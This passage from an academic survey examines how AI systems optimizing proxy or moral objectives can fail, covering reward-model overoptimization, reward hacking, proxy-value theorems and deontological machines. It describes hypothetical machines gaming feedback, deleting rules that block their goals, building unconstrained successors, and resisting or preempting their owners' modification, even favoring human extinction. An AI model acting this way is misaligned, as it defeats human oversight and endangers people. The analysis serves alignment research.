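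The same KL divergence does not indicate the same strength of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve similar gains, because a model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with its score.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose a developer covers the same distance *d* in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh judgments before each one. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. This gives some support to Hibbard's idea of a machine that keeps relearning what makes people happy. But the calculation assumes that later judgments are as trustworthy as earlier ones, which would be false if the machine had been manipulating the judges.

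The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They used models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Performance again rose and then fell, and many of the models allowed to move furthest from their starting point did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

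Sometimes the true score never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. This is an example of weak Goodhart, since the training changed the model's writing a great deal without improving its answers.

### How much optimization can the data support?

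A proxy that has learned from a few hundred judgments should support less optimization than one that has learned from a few hundred thousand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much less. Let K be the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the original model that the developer allows, and let M be the number of comparisons in the training data. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

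√min(K, log M)

so whichever of K and log M is smaller sets the limit.

They derived this by imagining a large set of possible responses whose true scores follow a bell curve. The best of *m* responses chosen at random is then about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above average. A divergence of K nats allows a system to choose roughly the best of *e*ᴷ responses, which gives a limit of √(2K). A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses and contains no information about the rest, so the other limit grows as the square root of log M. Their full formula also includes the share of responses that are relevant to a given request.

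Adding preference data therefore brings improvement very slowly. If data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we ignore the smaller terms, a developer who started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 requests from users of a public chatbot-comparison site, had a language model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons for the gold model to judge. They trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 comparisons, then searched for the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests.

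The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy with best-of-*n* sampling, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly, but with only ten points on the curve it hardly distinguishes the first two formulas. The square root of log M had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's verdicts, the square root of log M explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, and log M did about as well.

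The formula gives the best gain that a given amount of data can support, so it levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. In the mathematical model, an ideal proxy gives an average score to any response it has no information about, so more searching gains nothing. Real proxies also score unfamiliar responses by extending patterns from familiar ones. A hedonic adviser that had learned from 300,000 comparisons of ordinary evenings would have no evidence about creating ten billion minds. It would be fairly safe if it scored that plan as average, but not if it had learned that more company always makes an evening better and applied that pattern to the plan.

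### When another model stands in for people

One question Gao and colleagues gave their models was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, and the gold score dropped to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. That was the highest gold score of any answer they listed, although most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

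The experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues measure how far a proxy departs from a gold model. They do not measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments, or how far those judgments depart from what is good for people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball. A hedonic objective would have another gap, between what people choose and how much pleasure it brings them. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with retrained models to future work.

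Errors at these further stages could make overoptimization start sooner than the curves suggest. They could also partly cancel out, because the proxy is sometimes better than the gold model where the two disagree. We cannot tell from the experiments which would happen, or how bad the results would be in the physical world, where the worst outcome is much worse than a bad answer.

A gold model also gives a response the same score however many others it has already scored, so a language model can exploit its errors but can't change how it scores. People, by contrast, may come to want more flattery after months with a flattering adviser, and this change would count as success for a machine trained on their ratings.

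## Is the fault in having a single value, or in any fixed objective?

A machine that maximizes pleasure would sacrifice people's freedom, knowledge and friendships whenever doing so produced more pleasure. A natural explanation is that its objective contains too few values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the paperclip maximizer as a failure to balance several objectives, an ability every animal has. If this is right, an objective that counts autonomy and knowledge as well as pleasure should be much safer than one that counts only pleasure.

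Other researchers blame fixing any objective in advance. However many values the objective contains, it will probably be wrong somewhere, and a strong optimizer may exploit the error. Adding values would then help only to the extent that it removed errors.

### Values that the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) make the mathematical case against leaving values out of an objective. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as pleasure, knowledge and autonomy, and assume people want more of each. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The designer gives the machine an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises its score as far as it can.

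They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest level. Suppose the objective omits autonomy, and some autonomy is left when the machine has finished. The machine could reduce autonomy slightly and use the freed resources to produce more pleasure. Its score would rise, so it cannot have finished.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with happiness and beauty that works equally well for pleasure and autonomy. Let *x* be the amount of pleasure in the world and *y* the amount of autonomy, and suppose that the true value of the world is *x* + *y*. The possible worlds are those where neither amount is negative and

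2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each extra unit of pleasure or autonomy takes twice the resources of the one before. The best possible world has 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose a machine starts with 3 units of each and maximizes pleasure alone. If it leaves autonomy untouched until it runs out of spare resources, the world changes as follows:

| Stage | Pleasure | Autonomy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
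| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of autonomy gone | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The machine does some good at first, then destroys three units of autonomy to gain about two thirds of a unit of pleasure. But if it had started with only 2 units of each, for a total of 4, the final total of 4.25 would have been a small improvement.

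Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. They assume, roughly, that nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without the result becoming impossible or very bad, and that the missing attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects that attributes may not be able to fall that far. In the example above, the damage stops when autonomy reaches zero. Neth also objects that the assumption excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although a machine could obviously do harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

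Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It requires that today's world contain more than the minimum of some missing attribute, and that every possible world with the minimum be worse than today's. Where this holds, maximizing the objective eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The world with 3 units of each meets the condition, because no world without autonomy scores above 4.25, but the world with 2 units of each does not. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently pleasant world without autonomy would be better than ours will reject the condition.

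The argument applies to any missing attribute, so it is not specific to maximizing pleasure. A machine that maximized autonomy alone would end with 4.25 units of autonomy and no pleasure. The argument also applies to objectives with more than one value. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because these are easier to measure. The true value rises for a while and then falls, as it does with every other pair of attributes.

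Pluralism still helps in this model. Suppose knowledge matters as well, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30, where *z* is the amount of knowledge. Maximizing pleasure alone gives a true value of 4.8. Maximizing the sum of pleasure and autonomy gives 7.7, and maximizing the sum of all three gives 10.0. Adding autonomy to the objective makes the outcome much better, but knowledge falls to zero unless the designer adds it too.

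### All the values, with the wrong weights

Neth also points out that the model covers only "subset proxies", which leave out some attributes and get the rest right. A designer could instead include every relevant attribute but misjudge how much each one matters.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives of this kind, which they call tradeoff proxies. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute people value, but it may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. A machine that maximizes one ends at a point where raising any attribute would mean lowering another. Economists call the set of such points the Pareto frontier, and some points on it may be very bad. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible worlds have limits, there is a tradeoff proxy that leads to whichever point on the frontier people like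 least. In one of their examples, an agent that runs a restaurant has an objective that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the objective may still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

In the example of pleasure and autonomy, the worst point on the frontier has 4.25 units of pleasure and no autonomy. Suppose the designer has the machine maximize *x* + *wy*, where the correct weight *w* is 1:

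| Weight on autonomy | Pleasure | Autonomy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Giving autonomy half its proper weight reduces the value by less than 3%, but giving it a twentieth of that weight is as bad as leaving it out. Moderate errors in the weight do little harm here because each extra unit of pleasure is harder to produce than the last, so going to extremes is seldom worthwhile.

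Even the correct weights can produce an extreme world if a machine can keep trading one value for another at the same rate. Suppose it can exchange autonomy for pleasure one for one, and a pluralist counts a unit of pleasure as worth twice as much as a unit of autonomy. By the pluralist's own standard, the best world then contains only pleasure. A pluralist who rejects this result does not believe that overall value is a weighted sum. Perhaps each unit of a value matters more when there is less of it, so that the last bit of autonomy is worth a great deal of pleasure. An objective could include this idea, but the designer would have to specify how the value of each thing changes as it becomes scarce, as well as which things to value.

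### A single mistake

Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that match people's judgments almost everywhere. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each switch either sends its train straight on or turns it, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Score in the agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
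| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The objective is right about three settings out of four, and maximizing it causes the crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so an objective could be right about 99.9% of them and still give the highest score to the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong score can make an objective catastrophic in this way whenever people consider no outcome perfect. If people consider some outcomes perfect, a catastrophic objective generally has to be wrong about all of those too. When outcomes vary continuously, no test that tolerates any error can rule out a catastrophic objective, because the objective can match people's values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst outcome.

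These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that they are typical. If the agent's only mistake is to give a randomly chosen railway setting a score of 1.0, the trains crash in one case out of four. In two other cases a train makes an unnecessary turn, and in the fourth the mistake is harmless because it falls on the best setting. If the mistake is instead to give a random setting a score of zero, the trains never crash. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked objective is not particularly natural. They also cite evidence that machine learning tends to favor simple functions, which may make such spikes unlikely. But one badly overrated outcome is enough to mislead a strong optimizer, and a world with very many outcomes offers many chances for such an error.

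A single mistake can do as much harm when pleasure really is the only value. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give an example with three states, which we can retell as the life of a runner. The runner rests for about a hundred days worth 0 each, then has a miserable day of training worth −1 and a race day worth 20, and then has to rest again. This produces 19 units of pleasure about every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

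Now suppose that the machine's objective gives a training day a score of 1 instead of −1, because training leads to something good. If the machine lets the runner race, it collects 21 points every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day. If it keeps the runner in training forever, it collects 1 point a day, but the runner's pleasure is −1 every day, the worst possible life in the example.

This objective has one value, which is the right one, and it covers all three kinds of day. The designer's only error is mistaking a means for an end. Van Roy explains that machines that learn from people's choices are prone to this mistake because people often choose things for what they lead to. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to play a video game by having people compare short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program climbed the ladder and stayed at the top.

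### How much does a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Van Roy try to measure how much a designer would have to tell a very capable machine to make it safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, regardless of how the machine brings them about. A hedonic objective is one of these. An outcome can be a whole future history, and people's true preferences give each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the machine a proxy for these values. The machine then learns exactly how the world works and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

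Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two reference points. "Contemporary value" is the best expected result of a plan chosen without any information about the world or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but changes little. "Primordial value" is the best expected result of expertly pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with what people want. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. The designer picks a safety threshold between the two values, and any result below it counts as catastrophic. By this definition, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent machine seldom changes much.

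Let *r** be people's true values and *r̂* the proxy. The mutual information I(*r**; *r̂*) is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true values. It cannot exceed the length of the message, such as a program or a set of training data, that the designer used to convey them. Marklund and colleagues prove that a machine can stay at or above the safety threshold T only if

I(*r**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(T ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

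Here V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results behind it. D(*a* ‖ *b*) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*. Finally, *p* is the highest chance a capable machine could have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. In our numerical version, only one outcome in a thousand is safe, but a plan chosen blindly still has a 95% chance of turning out safely because it changes so little. The designer wants the machine to be safe at least 90% of the time. Only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer does not know which outcomes are attainable.

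In this thought experiment, we sort all the outcomes at random into a million piles. Only the outcomes in one pile are attainable, but the designer has to write the objective before finding out which pile it is. The machine will then choose the highest-scoring outcome in that pile. To be safe, the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every pile. Raising the chance of a safe outcome from 0.1% to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits of information for each pile, or 8.5 million bits in all.

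That is only about a megabyte, far less data than developers use to train a modern model. But if only one outcome in a trillion were attainable, the designer would need about a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be far larger. For an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, they think describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough guesses, and the conclusion depends on them.

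The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so we can't infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is terrible, even if the two are nearly identical. This is clearly false of people, since someone who hates one ruined city will hate another. Machine learning works because similar cases tend to have similar answers.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption. They sort outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the values of different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that *p* may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

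The size of the requirement depends heavily on that argument. Suppose instead that a group contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The machine could then almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the requirement would fall from 8.5 million bits to about 8.5. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of similarity to future work. The theorem explains why a fixed objective might need an enormous amount of information, but it does not establish that the objectives people would actually write need that much.

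### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor objective can be useful to a machine that does not optimize it too strongly. They call this Goldilocks' law. Let P₀ give an equal chance to every plan that looks best to someone with no information. The machine chooses a new set of probabilities P for the plans, so as to maximize

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P ‖ P₀)

The divergence D penalizes the machine for moving away from P₀, and λ sets the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the machine picks a plan at random from P₀. A positive λ multiplies each plan's original chance by *e* to the power of λ times its score, and the chances are then rescaled to add up to 1. As λ rises, high-scoring plans become more likely.

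Suppose a machine scores 100,000 plans. Of these, 90,000 change nothing and have a score and a true value of 0. Another 9,999 make people happier and have a score and a true value of 1. The last plan sedates everyone permanently. Its true value is −100, but it scores 2 because the machine's sensors register sedation as bliss.

| Optimization pressure λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
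| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −0.45 |
| 10 | −68.5 |
| No limit | −100 |

At a pressure of 3, the machine does much better than choosing at random, because it favors thousands of good plans and has only a 0.14% chance of choosing the bad one. At a pressure of 5, that chance rises to 1.4%, which is enough to make the machine do worse than choosing at random. The objective is the same in every row, so it cannot fully explain the disaster.

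According to the theorem, even a tiny amount of information about people's values is enough for some objective, at some level of optimization pressure, to improve on contemporary value. The only requirement is that some of the plans that looked equally good might really be better than others. But the improvement may be small, and a designer who doesn't know the true values can't use the theorem to find the right pressure.

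Designers could also keep changing the objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can lead a machine to the best possible world in their model. At each stage, the objective covers only two attributes, the one where extra resources would currently add the most value and the one where they would add the least, while the machine holds everything else constant. In the earlier example, once pleasure has reached 4 and autonomy has fallen to 2, raising autonomy a little takes far fewer resources than raising pleasure by the same amount, so under the new objective the machine would move resources back to autonomy.

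Neth doubts that this would work in practice. To choose the next objective, people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters, and designers use proxies because they cannot do that. In a less demanding version, people need only sense whether things are getting better or worse, then stop the machine and revise its objective if necessary. Even that can be hard to judge if the harm is slow to appear or has several causes, and this version works only if the machine lets people stop it.

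### What can a hedonist accept?

The results about missing values assume that pleasure is not the only thing that matters, which a hedonist denies. If the value of the world were just *x*, the machine that ended with 4.25 units of pleasure and no autonomy would have reached the best possible world. A hedonist can therefore accept Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that a strong pleasure-maximizer would sacrifice autonomy and still deny that this is a loss, because the proof doesn't settle what has value.

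Definitions of catastrophe have the same limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a new definition because they had come to think that comparing a machine with one pursuing an unrelated goal relies too much on guesses about what that other machine would achieve. Their new reference points are "baseline value", the value of what happens if nobody deploys the machine, and "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline might be a city that its players keep improving, and the orthogonal alternative a world of randomly scattered blocks or empty air. If B is the baseline value and O the orthogonal value, a result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, when

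V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is only slightly below the baseline. If a robot destroys half the difference between B and O, the outcome is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

Marklund and colleagues measure both reference points by the designer's own preferences. For a hedonist designer, a universe full of hedonium would be far above the baseline, so it would count as a great success under their definition. A hedonist who thought that life today contains more suffering than pleasure would prefer empty air to the present world, and then the definition would not apply, because it makes sense only when the baseline is better than the orthogonal alternative.

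Hedonists recognize only one kind of value, but they still have reason to worry about what an objective leaves out, because it can leave out some of the minds that experience pleasure. Neth notes that the attributes in the model could be the well-being of different people. Let *x* be Ann's pleasure and *y* be Bob's, and suppose the machine has a sensor only for Ann. It will use every resource on Ann and leave Bob with nothing, and total pleasure will be 4.25 when it could have been 6.64. Animals, future people and anyone else the sensors miss would be in Bob's position.

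On the other hand, monism may make an objective easier to specify. If what matters can be fully described in a million bits, a designer needs to convey only those million bits, however many outcomes are possible. The theory that only pleasure matters takes one sentence to state, but the designer still has to define pleasure. If a short definition is enough, a hedonist has a better chance of writing a correct objective than a pluralist, who has to describe several values and how they trade off. A long, messy definition would remove most of that advantage.

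### Can language models balance several goals?

Even if a designer chooses several values and sets a sensible limit on each, the machine still has to pursue them in a balanced way. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do this. They ran each model ten times for 100 steps in each of several simple simulations. At every step, the model received the current numbers and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

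Some of these simulations copied homeostasis, the way an animal keeps quantities such as its body temperature within a healthy range. The model had to keep a level near a target while it drifted at random by between −5 and 3 at each step. The model could raise the level by consuming something, and received one point for each unit consumed. If the level ended up more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance.

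The level fell by an average of 1 per step, so consuming about 1 unit per step would keep it steady. A model that started at the target and consumed 10 units per step would typically be 18 units too high after two steps. It would then gain 10 points for consuming and lose 180 for being that far above the target. Consuming more and more therefore scores badly in the simulation, and this was evident in the models' feedback, which gave gains and losses as separate numbers.

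In another simulation, the model split at most 10 units per step between two goals, whose totals started at 110 and 120. Each extra unit brought less reward than the one before, and the model lost points if the totals drifted apart. The best policy was to raise the lower total and then keep the two close together.

The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some runs they succeeded throughout. In others they began to pursue one goal and neglect the other, or pushed a level far past its target, sometimes with larger and larger actions. Having two goals seems to have been part of the difficulty. The models had no trouble waiting when a single level was too high, but with two levels they often failed to wait, even though the levels were independent.

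Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this behavior resembles that of a runaway optimizer, but they also suggest that the models may simply have been copying their own earlier actions. A model that has consumed 5 units several times in a row may continue because it is repeating the pattern in its context. That would be a failure to pursue the goals at all, not evidence of a hidden tendency to maximize one of them.

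Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified many of the failures by reading the logs, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail in the same way. They do show that a model's behavior can differ from the objective it is given. The scoring in these simulations included several objectives and penalized excess, and no strategy could exploit it, but the models still sometimes acted as if only one objective mattered.

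## Would another moral theory be safer in the same machine?

We can find out how much hedonism contributes to the danger by giving the same powerful agent a different moral theory. If every theory led to disaster, there would be little reason to blame hedonism in particular. Muehlhauser and Helm tried several such substitutions.

They dealt with negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering, in one sentence. A machine that minimized human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone, since without humans there is no human suffering. In the formula for net pleasure, this theory drops the pleasure and keeps the displeasure:

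V(*a*) = −Σᵢ *d*ᵢ(*a*)

No action can score above zero, and an empty world scores zero. A world of people who could not suffer would score just as well, so the theory doesn't require killing anyone, but killing may be quicker and more certain. The machine would also need fewer abilities than a pleasure-maximizer to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, making everyone alive miserable raised the pleasure-maximizer's score only if it could create more than 12 billion blissful minds, while a suffering-minimizer would not need to create any.

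### Giving people what they want

Another theory holds that what matters is whether people's desires are satisfied. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a machine with this goal to rewire our brains so that we wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. They argued that this would satisfy our desires better than building a utopia, because people's preferences are often incoherent and no possible world could satisfy them all. One person's desires can also conflict with another's, as when two runners both want to win the same race.

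These are real arguments, but they show only that a utopia would leave some desires unsatisfied. Whether rewiring scores higher depends on which desires the machine counts. Suppose each person has ten ordinary desires and one desire, ten times as strong, not to have their brain altered. A good society might satisfy eight of the ordinary desires and the strong one, scoring 18 out of 20. Rewiring would satisfy none of these desires but all the ones people have afterward, so the machine would rewire people if it counted their later desires but not if it counted their present ones. Hibbard relied on the same distinction when he replaced people's later ratings of a future with their present ones.

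Preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, has an answer to many stories about machines and morality. The stories usually end with something nobody wants, which a machine that gives people what they want has a reason to avoid. For example, if people hate the idea of doctors killing one patient to save five, their preferences count against it, and if they want to govern themselves, the machine has a reason to let them.

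A defender can add that duties are harder to program. They often depend on distinctions, such as killing versus letting die, that people draw by intuition and may have no clear counterpart in a machine. The potential victims of a powerful machine also care about what happens to them, whether or not it respected such distinctions. If this is right, the choice of theory matters a great deal, because the machine is just as powerful and still maximizes.

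The defense is weaker when only some people object, since the preferences of a large majority can outweigh those of a small minority. New minds are also a problem. If the machine counts the preferences of beings it creates, it can create trillions that want only what they already have, which would be hedonium with satisfied preferences in place of pleasure. If it counts only the people alive today, it has no direct reason to consider anyone born later. The machine also still has to infer what people want from what they say and do.

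Muehlhauser and Helm favored a theory of this family. They recommended looking at what people would want under better conditions, and cited Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. They hoped this would remove some contradictions in people's values and leave room for moral progress, but admitted that nobody knew how to calculate it, whose values to include, or how far those values would converge. So they thought some theories were less dangerous than others, but that none was ready to be used in the machine.

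### Rules outside and inside the goal

Other machine ethicists had proposed machines that obey rules. Muehlhauser and Helm first consider rules that the designers add outside the machine's goals. The machine would treat such a rule as an obstacle, and might delete it from its code or build another machine without it. This follows from the general argument that an agent has reason to remove whatever blocks its goal, but it assumes that the rule doesn't also forbid deleting code and building machines. If the rule does, the machine has to find another gap, and Muehlhauser and Helm simply expect that it will.

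If the designers put the rule inside the goals instead, they have to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and a definition based on pain in the nervous system would bring back the problems of defining pleasure. Rules can also conflict, and even a single rule can be impossible to obey if every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. These are specification gaps like the one in the hedonic objective, so they give no reason to think rules are worse than pleasure.

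Muehlhauser and Helm did not test most moral theories. They list thirteen more, including virtue ethics, Kant's ethics and the prima facie duties that the Andersons took from Ross, and invite readers to try them. For Kant's ethics, they say only that they believe it will fail for the same reasons as the others, and they cite other people's objections.

### When avoiding harm favors extinction

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) examines one of the untested families of moral theory in detail. Deontology holds that some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than how good their consequences are. It seems a safe choice for a machine because most versions include strong duties not to harm people.

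D'Alessandro first distinguishes moral alignment from safety. A machine is morally aligned only if it can judge nearly any action by plausible moral rules and those rules largely guide its behavior. It is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that talks only to a few thick-skinned researchers is safe but not morally aligned. A machine that sacrifices human test subjects for the greater good is unsafe, though it may be morally aligned by a consequentialist's standards.

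Strict deontologists think certain acts are always wrong, even when a million lives are at stake. Many contemporary deontologists hold the more moderate view that harms count for much more than benefits of the same size. If a harm counts *k* times as much as an equal benefit, this view forbids killing one person to save five only if *k* is greater than 5.

Suppose that someone's life would contain 70 units of pleasure and 30 of pain. If creating a person means causing all the pleasures and pains of their life, then with *k* = 5 the pains count as 150, and creating this person is wrong by a margin of 80, even though they might be very glad to be alive. Creating someone would be permissible only if their life would contain more than five times as much pleasure as pain. D'Alessandro points out that this argument doesn't depend on the philosopher David Benatar's claim that most lives are very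 bad.

A deontologist could refuse to use the same *k* in both cases. Killing one person to save five harms someone for the sake of others, while the pains and pleasures of a life belong to the same person. Few deontologists object when surgeons cut open unconscious patients for the patients' own good. But these patients are already ill and need the operation, whereas someone who doesn't exist needs nothing. A machine's designers would have to settle this dispute in human ethics before they knew what their machine would do.

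A machine that concluded that creating people was wrong might refuse to help create them. Its owners would then probably replace it with a more compliant one. If it expected them to modify it, or to use it to develop technology for settling other galaxies, it might try to stop them first.

Deontologists usually say that duties are agent-relative, meaning that each agent has a duty not to do wrong, which is different from a duty to reduce the amount of wrongdoing in the world. This explains why I should not kill one person to stop other people from killing five. It also seems to keep the machine from killing people to stop them from having children. But it leaves open how the machine should treat its own future wrongs:

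| Wrongs the machine tries to minimize | Would it commit one wrong now to prevent five by other people? | To prevent five of its own later? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Yes | Yes |
| Its own, at any time | No | Yes |
| Its own, now | No | No |

D'Alessandro worries about the machine in the middle row. If it expects people to make it help create 10²³ future beings, and thinks creating each one is wrong, it may prefer to kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now. Several philosophers defend the corresponding view about humans, that we should violate one right if this is the only way to avoid violating more later.

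The duties that replaced JEREMY's pleasure scores do not clearly rule this out. On Ross's theory, a strong duty not to harm existing people could be outweighed by an even stronger duty not to create a far larger number of people who will suffer.

The machine in the bottom row would not attack anyone to prevent its own later wrongs, so it looks like the safest of the three. But if it also has a goal that its duty obstructs, it may have a reason to build a successor without that duty, since it gives no weight to the successor's later conduct. Designers could close this gap by making the machine care about its future conduct, but that would move it back toward the middle row. They could tell it to prevent future wrongs without ever committing one now. D'Alessandro thinks such a machine might still sterilize people by nonlethal means if its rules allowed that, or try to persuade a few powerful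 leaders that humanity should die out.

The scenario requires a powerful machine that is confident in its theory, counts procreation as a serious wrong, and regards its owners' future uses of it as its own acts. D'Alessandro accepts that the last condition is unclear for copies and replacements. Most people who reasoned their way to endorsing human extinction would decide that they had made a mistake, but D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on a machine to do the same. This concern is close to Muehlhauser and Helm's assumption of literalness, which might not hold for a machine that had absorbed ordinary moral doubt from human writing.

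### Contracts and coin flips

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Hardly anyone would agree to principles that required human extinction, which may make the theory safer, but D'Alessandro argues that the machine has to decide which rejections are reasonable. If it is certain that procreation wrongs children by exposing them to serious harm without their consent, it may dismiss everyone who disagrees as irrational. A contractualist machine could also see nothing wrong with persuading people to voluntarily stop having children.

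A different kind of deontologist denies that harms to different people add up. On this view, associated with the philosopher John Taurek, the deaths of a million people are no worse than the death of one, because no single person suffers a million deaths. Some who hold it would choose between saving a small group and a large one by tossing a coin weighted by the size of each group. If a machine had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this method would give a one-in-three chance of extinction, and a fair coin would give a one-in-two chance.

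But because the machine doesn't add up pleasures across minds, it also wouldn't choose a plan that made everyone alive miserable for the sake of billions of new blissful minds. Such a plan can win only if the new minds' total pleasure outweighs what existing people lose. The machine therefore has less reason to cause such a catastrophe, though also less reason to prevent one. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, similarly argues that skepticism about adding up people's claims conflicts with giving priority to the far future, because each future person has only a weak complaint if we fail to reduce a risk of catastrophe.

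D'Alessandro considers three ways to make deontology safer. Designers could add overriding safety duties, but these might contradict the rest of the theory. Designers could instead make harms count only twice as much as benefits, which would permit creating the person with 70 units of pleasure and 30 of pain, but would also permit killing one person to save five. The theory resembles consequentialism more as the weights get closer to equal. A third option is to use a libertarian theory based on self-ownership, which may avoid the objection to procreation because creating a child isn't obviously using the child. But such a theory might also protect someone who bought up all of a scarce medicine, or who engineered viruses in a garage. D'Alessandro doubts that any of these is a simple route to safety.

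### The paralysis argument

The weight deontologists give to harm causes trouble for humans too. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that it implies we should do as little as possible. For example, driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg. The trip may therefore change who is born, and those people and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others.

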